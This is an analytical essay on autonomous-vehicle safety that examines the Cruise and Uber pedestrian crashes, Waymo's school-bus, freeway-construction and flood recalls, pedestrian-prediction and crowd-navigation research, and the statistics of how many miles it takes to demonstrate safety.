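The collision system already treated every unidentified object as a person, but it had no equally cautious default for where that person was. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback if nobody is under the car, but the software started to pull over without establishing that. A side camera showed the feet and lower legs of the woman under the car throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

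A separate monitor that compared the rotation of the wheels ended the dragging. It didn't recognise a person either, but it detected that the car wasn't moving as it should. Without it, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. A crude check that works differently from the main system can therefore be worth having even if it can't tell what is wrong.

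Engineers call the intended end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, which isn't necessarily the one with the least risk. He argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. Waiting can block traffic. Stranded Cruise cars had already done so and drawn heavy criticism, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. But after a collision with a possible pedestrian, a few seconds of blocked traffic is a minor concern. If the connection fails, staying still remains the better default unless the stopped car is in immediate danger, for example on a railway crossing. Exponent similarly concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would have investigated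 before driving on.

Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this accident. The company had paused its driverless fleet two days after California suspended its permits. The US regulator NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its first two crash reports but left it out of both. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, as Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*.

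Road testing would probably not have revealed the fault beforehand. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven a little over five million. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is between 5% and 39%. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding the fault by listing the pull-over manoeuvre's assumptions, starting with the assumption that the space under the car is empty, and testing what happens when each one is false.

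## Adapting to people who also adapt

A car travelling at 36 km/h on dry asphalt needs about a second and a half to stop. In that time, an adult walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.3 metres, and a child running at 4 metres per second covers 6.2 metres. The car therefore has to act on a prediction of where each person will be and revise that prediction several times a second as they move.

Engineers can freeze a car's braking model between releases, but the car has to keep revising its predictions of what nearby people will do. With a fixed prediction that everyone would keep moving as they were, it would hit people who turned into its path. A fixed worst-case prediction would force it to crawl whenever a child was within about six metres of its path, and on some streets that would be most of the day.

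### Losing confidence in a prediction

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, worked out a middle course. Their robot assumes that a person is heading for some goal, and that she is less likely to take a step the further it leads her out of her way:

P(step) ∝ e^(−β × detour)

Here the detour is the extra distance in metres. If β is large, the robot predicts that she will walk almost straight to the goal. If β is zero, it treats every step as equally likely.

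Other researchers call β the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the confidence that the model deserves, because someone who walks around a coffee spill is perfectly rational and the robot just doesn't know about the coffee. After each step, the robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule:

new P(β) = P(step given β) × old P(β) / (the same product summed over all values of β)

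Suppose a woman is crossing a hall towards a distant door in one-metre steps. The robot considers only two values of β, 3 (the model is good) and 0 (the model is useless). A step to the side adds about one metre to her route, and a step back adds two.

| Her step | Probability if β = 3 | Probability if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 90.7% | 25% |
| Left | 4.5% | 25% |
| Right | 4.5% | 25% |
| Back | 0.2% | 25% |

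The robot starts undecided, at 50%. Two steps straight ahead raise its belief in the good model to 93%. Then she steps left, and the belief becomes

0.045 × 0.93 / (0.045 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.07) ≈ 0.70

A second step to the left lowers it to 30% and a third to 7%.

As the belief falls, the robot avoids a wider region. Before she turns, the robot estimates a 0.6% chance that she will be two metres further left after two more steps. The estimate rises to 2% after her first step to the left and to nearly 6% after her third. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%, so it would avoid that spot after one unexpected step.

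A long spell of predictable walking could make this update dangerously slow. After ten steps straight ahead, she would have to take eight steps to the left before the belief fell below half. The researchers therefore move the belief part of the way back towards an even spread between updates, so that old observations count for less. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, two steps to the left are enough, however long she had walked straight.

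They tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and replaying them to a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, adapting the confidence made little difference. When people had to walk around a spill the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them than drones with fixed high or low confidence, and also arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive drone kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner. Adaptation didn't trade safety against speed in these tests, but the recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and each test involved only one person.

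The safety calculation can also underestimate risk. It uses the risk at a path's most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole path, so a path with ten moments at 0.9% would pass even though the total could approach 9%. Fisac and colleagues reply that the robot keeps replanning and can change course as the risk rises. But their drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the person's walking speed, so it could not count on moving out of her way at the last moment.

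Bajcsy and colleagues extended the approach to several robots and several people in 2019. Computation grows quickly, because ten values of β and five possible goals make 50 combinations for each person. A successor, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), speeds up the inference with specialised hardware.

### The Uber death in Tempe

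On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software revised its prediction of her many times but hardly learned anything from how she moved. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the sequence in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

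| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
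| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It then had no speed or direction for her, and predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the lane like traffic. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A much simpler program that ignored her classification and assumed she would keep walking in a straight line would probably have predicted the collision.

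The changing labels were a sign that the model did not fit. In the method of Fisac and colleagues, a poor fit would have widened the region the car avoided. Uber's software instead made its narrowest prediction, a fixed point, for an object it couldn't identify.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. The car would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

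Those limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s², increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Even within them, the car could have stopped from 45 mph in about 42 metres, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. It therefore needed to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact, and its sensors had detected her three and a half seconds before that. After the crash, Uber loosened the limit on how quickly deceleration could increase. A rough calculation that ignores any lag in the brakes suggests that, under the looser limit, the car would have slowed to around 23 mph by impact even if it had started braking only 1.2 seconds before.

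The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. As in the Cruise accident, a simpler, independent system could have limited the harm.

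Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and remove the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

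### Robots that cannot move in a crowd

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a machine can also be too cautious to work. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner classifies every path through a crowd as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide has to pass between two people who are two metres apart, and it allows for each of them to drift sideways at 35 centimetres per second. After two seconds, the gap could be as narrow as the robot, and after that it could be too narrow to pass through. If there are people on every side, the robot rejects every path that takes longer than two seconds. Confidence-aware prediction could make this worse, because people in a crowd keep stepping aside for each other, which makes them seem to stray from their goals.

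Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each person's movement wouldn't solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) goes further, arguing that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path in advance could freeze. If people are walking 50 centimetres apart, a robot 60 centimetres wide has no gap to pass through, even with perfect predictions. A person gets through such a crowd because the others make room.

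Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. Their method gives each combination of paths a probability, which is high if every path looks natural on its own and falls towards zero if any two come too close. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination, in which people usually give way a little. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this kind of planner in 488 runs among real people. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of theirs.

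That is strong support for modelling cooperation, but a robot that counts on people to make room makes them partly responsible for avoiding a collision, and someone looking at a phone may not move. Fisac and colleagues instead assumed that the person doesn't react to the robot at all and that the robot is responsible for keeping its distance. A slow robot can combine the two approaches. At half a metre per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking of 1 m/s², it stops within 28 centimetres, so it can edge forward and stop if nobody moves. A car at 36 km/h needs more than nine metres to stop, so it can't test people's cooperation this way.

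*Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians are likely to box the robot in and steers it around the area where that would happen, so it does not rely on their cooperation. It is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre. According to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid entirely in denser crowds unless people cooperate.

### Pedestrians who learn that cars will stop

People also predict machines, and may change their behavior once they know what a machine will do. Someone waiting to cross a road weighs the time saved by going now against the chance of being hit. Suppose crossing now saves her ten seconds, and she considers being hit as bad as waiting ten million seconds, nearly four months. She should cross if the chance of being hit is below one in a million. The chance may well be higher than that with a human driver, who may be drunk or distracted, but it may be lower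 with a car she trusts to stop.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to model encounters at a crosswalk as a game of chicken. In his model, a pedestrian gives way to an ordinary car but crosses in front of a self-driving car, which gives way to her. He thinks this could improve cities by giving pedestrians more control of the street.

An early field experiment found less change than the model predicts. In 2016, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues at Stanford University hid a driver in a car-seat costume and watched 67 people meet the apparently driverless car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most encounters went smoothly, but not when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. However, these people were perhaps meeting such a car for the first time, while Millard-Ball's prediction is about people who have had months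 or years to learn that the cars always stop. A better test would observe the same streets as a robotaxi service grows.

If pedestrians do learn that they can stop a car by stepping in front of it, cars will be slow on busy streets, and a car may block a bus or leave a passenger stuck among people who are harassing the car. A more assertive car could deter people from stepping out, but only if they believe that it might not stop, and a company could make that belief true only by having its cars sometimes not stop.

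A car that learned from its own trips could become assertive without anyone intending it. Whenever it kept its speed and a pedestrian stepped back, it would have more evidence that pedestrians step back. Suppose one person in a thousand doesn't, and a car has 20 such encounters a day. After a month, or 600 encounters, there is a 55% chance that every pedestrian it met stepped back. A fleet of 4,000 cars that behaved the same way would meet about 80 people a day who didn't step back.

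Many of those exceptions would be people who aren't making a strategic choice, such as small children, or adults who are drunk or haven't seen the car. The NTSB concluded that drugs may have impaired the judgment of the woman in Tempe. Cars can reasonably adapt how they signal what they are about to do, how promptly they set off, and whether they edge forward at walking pace. But the speed and distance at which they pass a person should not depend on how often other people have given way. If that makes traffic too slow, a city can add signals or crossings, which seems fairer than having cars frighten people off the road.

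### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, adds detail to the first reports. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned a corner. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, ran between it and the SUV ahead, and crossed into the path of the Waymo car, which hit her with the right side of its front end.

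The speed limit there was 25 mph and the car was doing 17. About 40 feet before the crash site, however, a zone with a limit of 15 mph had ended, and that small difference could have mattered. The same braking over the same distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. Here it took off about

17² − 6² = 253

so if the girl had appeared just as far ahead, the car would have stopped before reaching her from any speed below √253, or 15.9 mph. At 15 mph it would have stopped roughly a foot short of her. The published speeds are rounded and the real margin might have been smaller, but the calculation doesn't depend on how hard the car braked.

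This is missing from Waymo's comparison with a human driver, who the company says would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo's reference driver is unimpaired and always watching the conflict, according to slides by Victor (2021). The model simulates three responses for that driver (braking, or braking while steering left or right) and counts the best result. This is a demanding standard for reactions, and the car beat it. But the comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been going 17 mph.

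Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful driver would already have slowed down, because a child coming out between vehicles is an ordinary event at drop-off time. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. His criticism of the comparison is convincing. It is less clear that the car ignored its surroundings, since it was going 8 mph below the limit. It may have been driving cautiously or still accelerating after the turn. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video, which could help settle this.

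NTSB's account does not give a probable cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the regulator's own investigation, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA is examining how the software is meant to behave in and near school zones at drop-off and pick-up times, whether the cars keep to posted speed limits there, and what the Waymo car did after the impact. Cruise's car had pulled over without waiting for a person to direct it, but according to NTSB, this one stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane until a remote worker, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb.

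The choice of comparison also affects how a company improves its cars. If engineers judge each new version by how it responds once a child is visible, they will favor faster braking, which is useful. But a version that approached the same queue at 12 mph might avoid the emergency altogether, and a test that starts every version at 17 mph would not measure that benefit.

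## Frozen models and fleet updates

The main alternative to letting cars learn on the road is to freeze the software in every car and do the learning centrally. The company collects recordings from the fleet, picks out the cases that went badly or looked unusual, and retrains its models on them. It then tests the new version on the situations that prompted the change and on situations the old version handled well, to check that nothing has got worse. If the new version passes, the company installs it in a few cars, watches them, extends the release in stages, and withdraws it if a fault appears.

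Waymo's account of a recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes part of how the company updates its fleet. Waymo releases software on a regular schedule, monitors its cars in use, and can send out a "hotfix" between releases. A Field Safety Committee decides on hotfixes, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. All driverless cars get the latest release. The filing doesn't mention individual cars learning, though it doesn't rule it out.

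### The school-bus recall

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign) is extended. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In mid-September 2025, most of the fleet received a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

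The feature for making way had not changed, so testing it alone might well have missed the fault. Engineers would have had to test the new predictions together with everything that used them.

The first event Waymo later traced to the fault was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past its stop arm. On the same date in Atlanta, a car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a bus and along its whole left side while students were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's first explanation, reported in CBS News' *Federal agency investigating how Waymos handle stopped school buses*, was that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the Atlanta car as it turned. If so, that car had a different problem from the one Waymo later fixed.

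In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The committee approved a hotfix on October 30. Waymo then validated it and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. In its filing, Waymo attributed 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The citations all fell between September 25 and November 14.

A staged release would have had little chance of catching this fault early. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or some 18 million between mid-September and November 17, so the fault produced roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had first installed the August software in 5% of its cars for two weeks, those cars would have driven 200,000 miles, with about a 12% chance of even one citation. (Some violations lead to no citation, so the company's own monitoring could have done better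 than that.)

Releasing updates in stages also delays repairs. The last of the 12 citations came nine days after Waymo began installing the hotfix. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025), the Austin school district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo reassured it about the updates in a letter of November 5. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software.

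That can't explain a later violation in Austin. The school district told CBS News in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that by December 1 it had counted a 20th violation, which happened after the update had reached every car. Atlanta's public schools knew of six. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, so some of the others probably had another cause. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while students were getting on and off buses, but a district spokesman said the company refused.

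Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Every car had the fix by then, so the recall documented the fault without changing the cars.

An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026 shows how a different failure could lead to the same violation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Two days later, there was another violation involving a bus on a special-needs route.

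The car had correctly stopped, and its uncertainty was justified. A software fix that made cars wait for school buses would not have prevented this violation if a remote worker could still override it. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which suggests matching human drivers would be a very low standard here.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and unrecorded violations don't lead to citations.

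### Closed freeways

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, said that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Within a year, Waymo's cars had trouble with both construction and police activity.

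NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that in Phoenix, one Waymo car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

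The remedy made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

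The problem returned by autumn, with Waymo recording eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On November 5, three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (a "traffic break"). Waymo then changed its operational design domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

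California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on the state's freeways on November 11. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted that neither the earlier restriction nor the corrective actions after May had prevented the new incidents. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Waymo has since suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

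On November 19, Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes. The recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall.

The other recall that day covers the same cars but concerns officers directing traffic by hand. On May 8, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6, so this recall, unlike the one for closed lanes, already had a fix.

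The car needed to keep applying the officer's instruction when the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier movements whenever it reclassified her.

### Narrowing the domain when no fix is ready

A company can often restrict where its cars drive long before it can correct their software. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed but did not stop. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy on May 6.

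| Problem | First event in Waymo's account | Interim limit on driving | Software fix in all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | None at school hours, according to the Austin district | November 17, 2025 (56 days) |
| Flooded fast roads | April 20, 2026 | Same day | Not ready on May 6 |
| Freeway construction | April 11, 2026 | Restrictions in April and again from May 19 | June 29, 2026 (79 days) |
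| Officers directing traffic | May 8, 2026 | None reported | November 6, 2026 (182 days) |

A limit works best when the car can obey it without using the ability that failed. A car can obey a ban on all freeways by using its map. To avoid only the freeways with closures, the car or the company must know where the closures are. On November 6, Waymo tried to reduce its exposure to closures, but the attempt failed within three days. The flooding limit had a similar weakness because it relied on predicting where water would collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets. Until a fix is ready, the company should therefore exclude an area noticeably larger than the one where the fault is known to occur.

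The drawback is that the cars drive less. If passengers switch to human drivers on the freeway, crashes could increase overall. But the people in a construction zone don't benefit from those rides, and they are the ones a car endangers when it drives in at speed. Waymo didn't adopt a limit for the school buses, where the case for one seems clearest because the district had asked for it to apply only a few hours a day.

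### Fixing one situation at a time

Waymo's recalls involve a school bus, a flooded lane, a construction zone and an officer's signal. In all but the flood, a temporary instruction overrides what the map and the ordinary rules of the road allow. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that driving is a social activity with endless variations of this kind, and expects companies to solve them one after another, much as people do when they learn to drive.

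Whether fleet updates work depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose a fleet has one serious failure per million miles. If ten kinds of situation cause 90% of the failures, fixing those ten reduces the rate to one per ten million miles. If a thousand kinds contribute equally, fixing ten leaves 99% of the failures. Each remaining kind would appear about once in a billion miles, and Waymo's fleet would take around five years to drive that far at its early 2026 pace.

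The evidence from Waymo is mixed. Its cars have had no school-bus citations since March, which suggests that repeated corrections can eventually handle one kind of situation. The closures suggest that even a named situation has many variants, because a car that recognises one arrangement of signs and cones may not recognise the next. The school-bus fault also came from an update that was presumably meant to improve the cars' predictions.

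A broader correction would make cars treat any temporary instruction as binding until they have good evidence that it has ended. Engineers could test this correction on kinds of closure withheld from the training data. Passing that test would be much stronger evidence that the correction works broadly than passing only on the layouts from past incidents.

Waymo called the two November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It also says the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, and it points to its overall record. In December 2025 the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). The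 Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

That record is good evidence against the claim that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, but it is a weak reply to the DMV. Public freeway service had only just begun when Waymo published those figures, and an injury count leaves out cars that drive through construction zones or pass school buses without hitting anyone. Waymo points out in its filing that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. That ability does reduce the danger, but the car in Santa Monica hit a child even though it had detected her and braked hard.

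### Choosing what to learn from

Retraining on more data does not by itself prepare a car for rare situations, because most recordings show ordinary driving. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, propose that a car should detect when it cannot handle a situation, hand control to an expert, and learn mainly from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. They call the method SAGE, for self-aware guided exploration.

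A group of neural networks predicts what will happen over the next few moments. From these predictions, the car calculates a number that the researchers call fear:

fear = β × (predicted chance of a safety violation) + (1 − β) × (uncertainty of the prediction)

where β sets the balance between the two. A second number, curiosity, measures how far the last prediction was from what actually happened. The expert takes over when fear exceeds a threshold that falls as curiosity rises:

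threshold = highest − ρ × (highest − lowest)

where ρ runs from 0 on familiar roads to 1 on very unfamiliar ones. Suppose the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6 and fear is 0.4. On a fairly familiar road, with ρ at 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 and the car keeps control. On a strange one, with ρ at 0.75, it is 0.3 and the expert takes over.

The car then imitates the expert's recorded actions, giving each a weight of

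e^(value of the expert's action − value of its own)

so it learns most from moments when the expert's choice looks much better. Training also penalises actions that lead to high fear.

The researchers tested SAGE in simulation on traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded, and on versions in which they made the other vehicles behave more dangerously. These are the collision rates on 100 scenes kept out of training:

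| Method | Recorded traffic | More dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning by trial and reward (SAC) | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| An earlier method with a learned fear signal (FNI-RL) | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE did much better than the two other methods in dangerous traffic, but it still crashed in 13% of those scenes, which is far too often for use on a road. The comparison also favors SAGE because only SAGE had an expert to learn from. That expert was a separately trained policy, and the published results don't include its collision rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right moments and how much came from having an expert.

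Tests on a small ground robot give a fairer comparison. SAGE completed all 80 trials across four indoor courses, while two other methods that also learned from human guidance completed 70 and 67. Two of the courses had a moving obstacle, but it was another vehicle, not a person, and the robot averaged less than half a metre per second. On one of these courses, the expert stopped when the obstacle crossed in front, but after several rounds of learning the robot drove behind it instead. This saves time, but near people an engineer might well prefer that the robot stop.

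The uncertainty measure has a weakness that matters in rare situations. Each network estimates the uncertainty of its own prediction, and SAGE averages those estimates without accounting for disagreement between the predictions. If three networks predict that a gap will be 2, 10 and 18 metres wide, each give or take one metre, the average uncertainty is one metre, although at least two of the predictions must be badly wrong. Curiosity can correct for this only after a prediction has failed. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be unreliable in highly unusual situations or when sensors degrade, and they don't present the method as a guarantee of safety.

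SAGE doesn't require a car to change its own weights on the road. A company could record the moments when fear crossed the threshold, retrain centrally, and test and release the result like any other fleet update. The experts would still need to be right. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin asked for help when it should have, but the answer it got was wrong. A learning system that stored that exchange as a demonstration would have been learning to pass school buses. SAGE gives less weight to expert actions that look worse than the car's own, but it compares them using learned value estimates, which could also be wrong in that situation.

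## How much evidence a change needs

A retrained version of a car's software has no driving record of its own. The most direct way to judge it is to let it drive and count what goes wrong. A short calculation shows how far it would have to drive to provide enough evidence.

If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). Suppose it does manage n miles without one. The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

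e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 2.996 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Turned around, it means that showing a rate below r takes about 3/r miles without a death.

As human drivers get safer, an autonomous vehicle must drive farther without a death to show that it matches them. American drivers had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). The required distance is 250 million miles at a rate of 1.2 and 273 million at 1.10. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles, although the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below the full-year rate.

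A software version that has driven 20 million miles without a death supports only an upper limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 12.5 times the 2024 human rate. The car may be far safer, but 20 million miles is too few to show it. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it covers 20 million miles in five weeks and 273 million in 16 months. A company that releases software regularly will have replaced the version several times in those 16 months.

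The test also rejects many good cars. A car with a fifth of the death rate of human driving has a 45% chance of at least one death in 273 million miles. After one death, the distance needed to pass the test rises to about 430 million miles.

### RAND's mileage estimates

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made this argument well known. (Kalra went on to co-write RAND's model of early deployment.) They used the human rates for 2013 and asked two harder questions as well. All their answers are for 95% confidence:

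| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

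The last row comes from

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²

where h is the human rate and λ the car's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The distance grows rapidly as the two rates get closer, so a car that is only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling autonomous cars. A fleet of 100 test cars would have needed about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles required to assess deaths. Waymo's fleet would need nearly 60 years, so the conclusion still holds for deaths. It is weaker for injuries, which require 161 million miles, because Waymo now drives that far in under a year. Soon after the report came out, Bishop (2016) suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*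 that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will keep preventing deaths whoever is driving.

For an update, though, the natural comparison is the previous version, and the difference is usually small. Suppose engineers know the old rate well and want the same confidence and chance of detection. To detect a 10% rise, they need enough driving to produce about 640 events at the old rate. At Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that takes about 950 million miles, or almost five years. Detecting a doubling takes about 14 million miles, or less than a month. Engineers can therefore use injury counts to detect a very bad update reasonably soon, but not a slightly bad one.

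### Counting the old version's miles

Counting the old version's miles shortens the test. This is fair if the change cannot have affected safety, as when software only learns a preferred cabin temperature. For most other changes, someone first has to argue that the new version is no less safe.

Pooling versions without that argument can hide a serious fault. Suppose one version drives 90 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million, and its successor drives 10 million with 1.2. Together they have 66 crashes in 100 million miles, or 0.66 per million. That looks like ordinary variation from 0.6, yet the version now on the road has twice the injury crash rate of the last. Waymo's pooling of its releases makes sense for judging the programme as a whole, but it leaves the newest release almost unexamined, because the more miles earlier releases have driven, the less the newest one affects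 the pooled rate.

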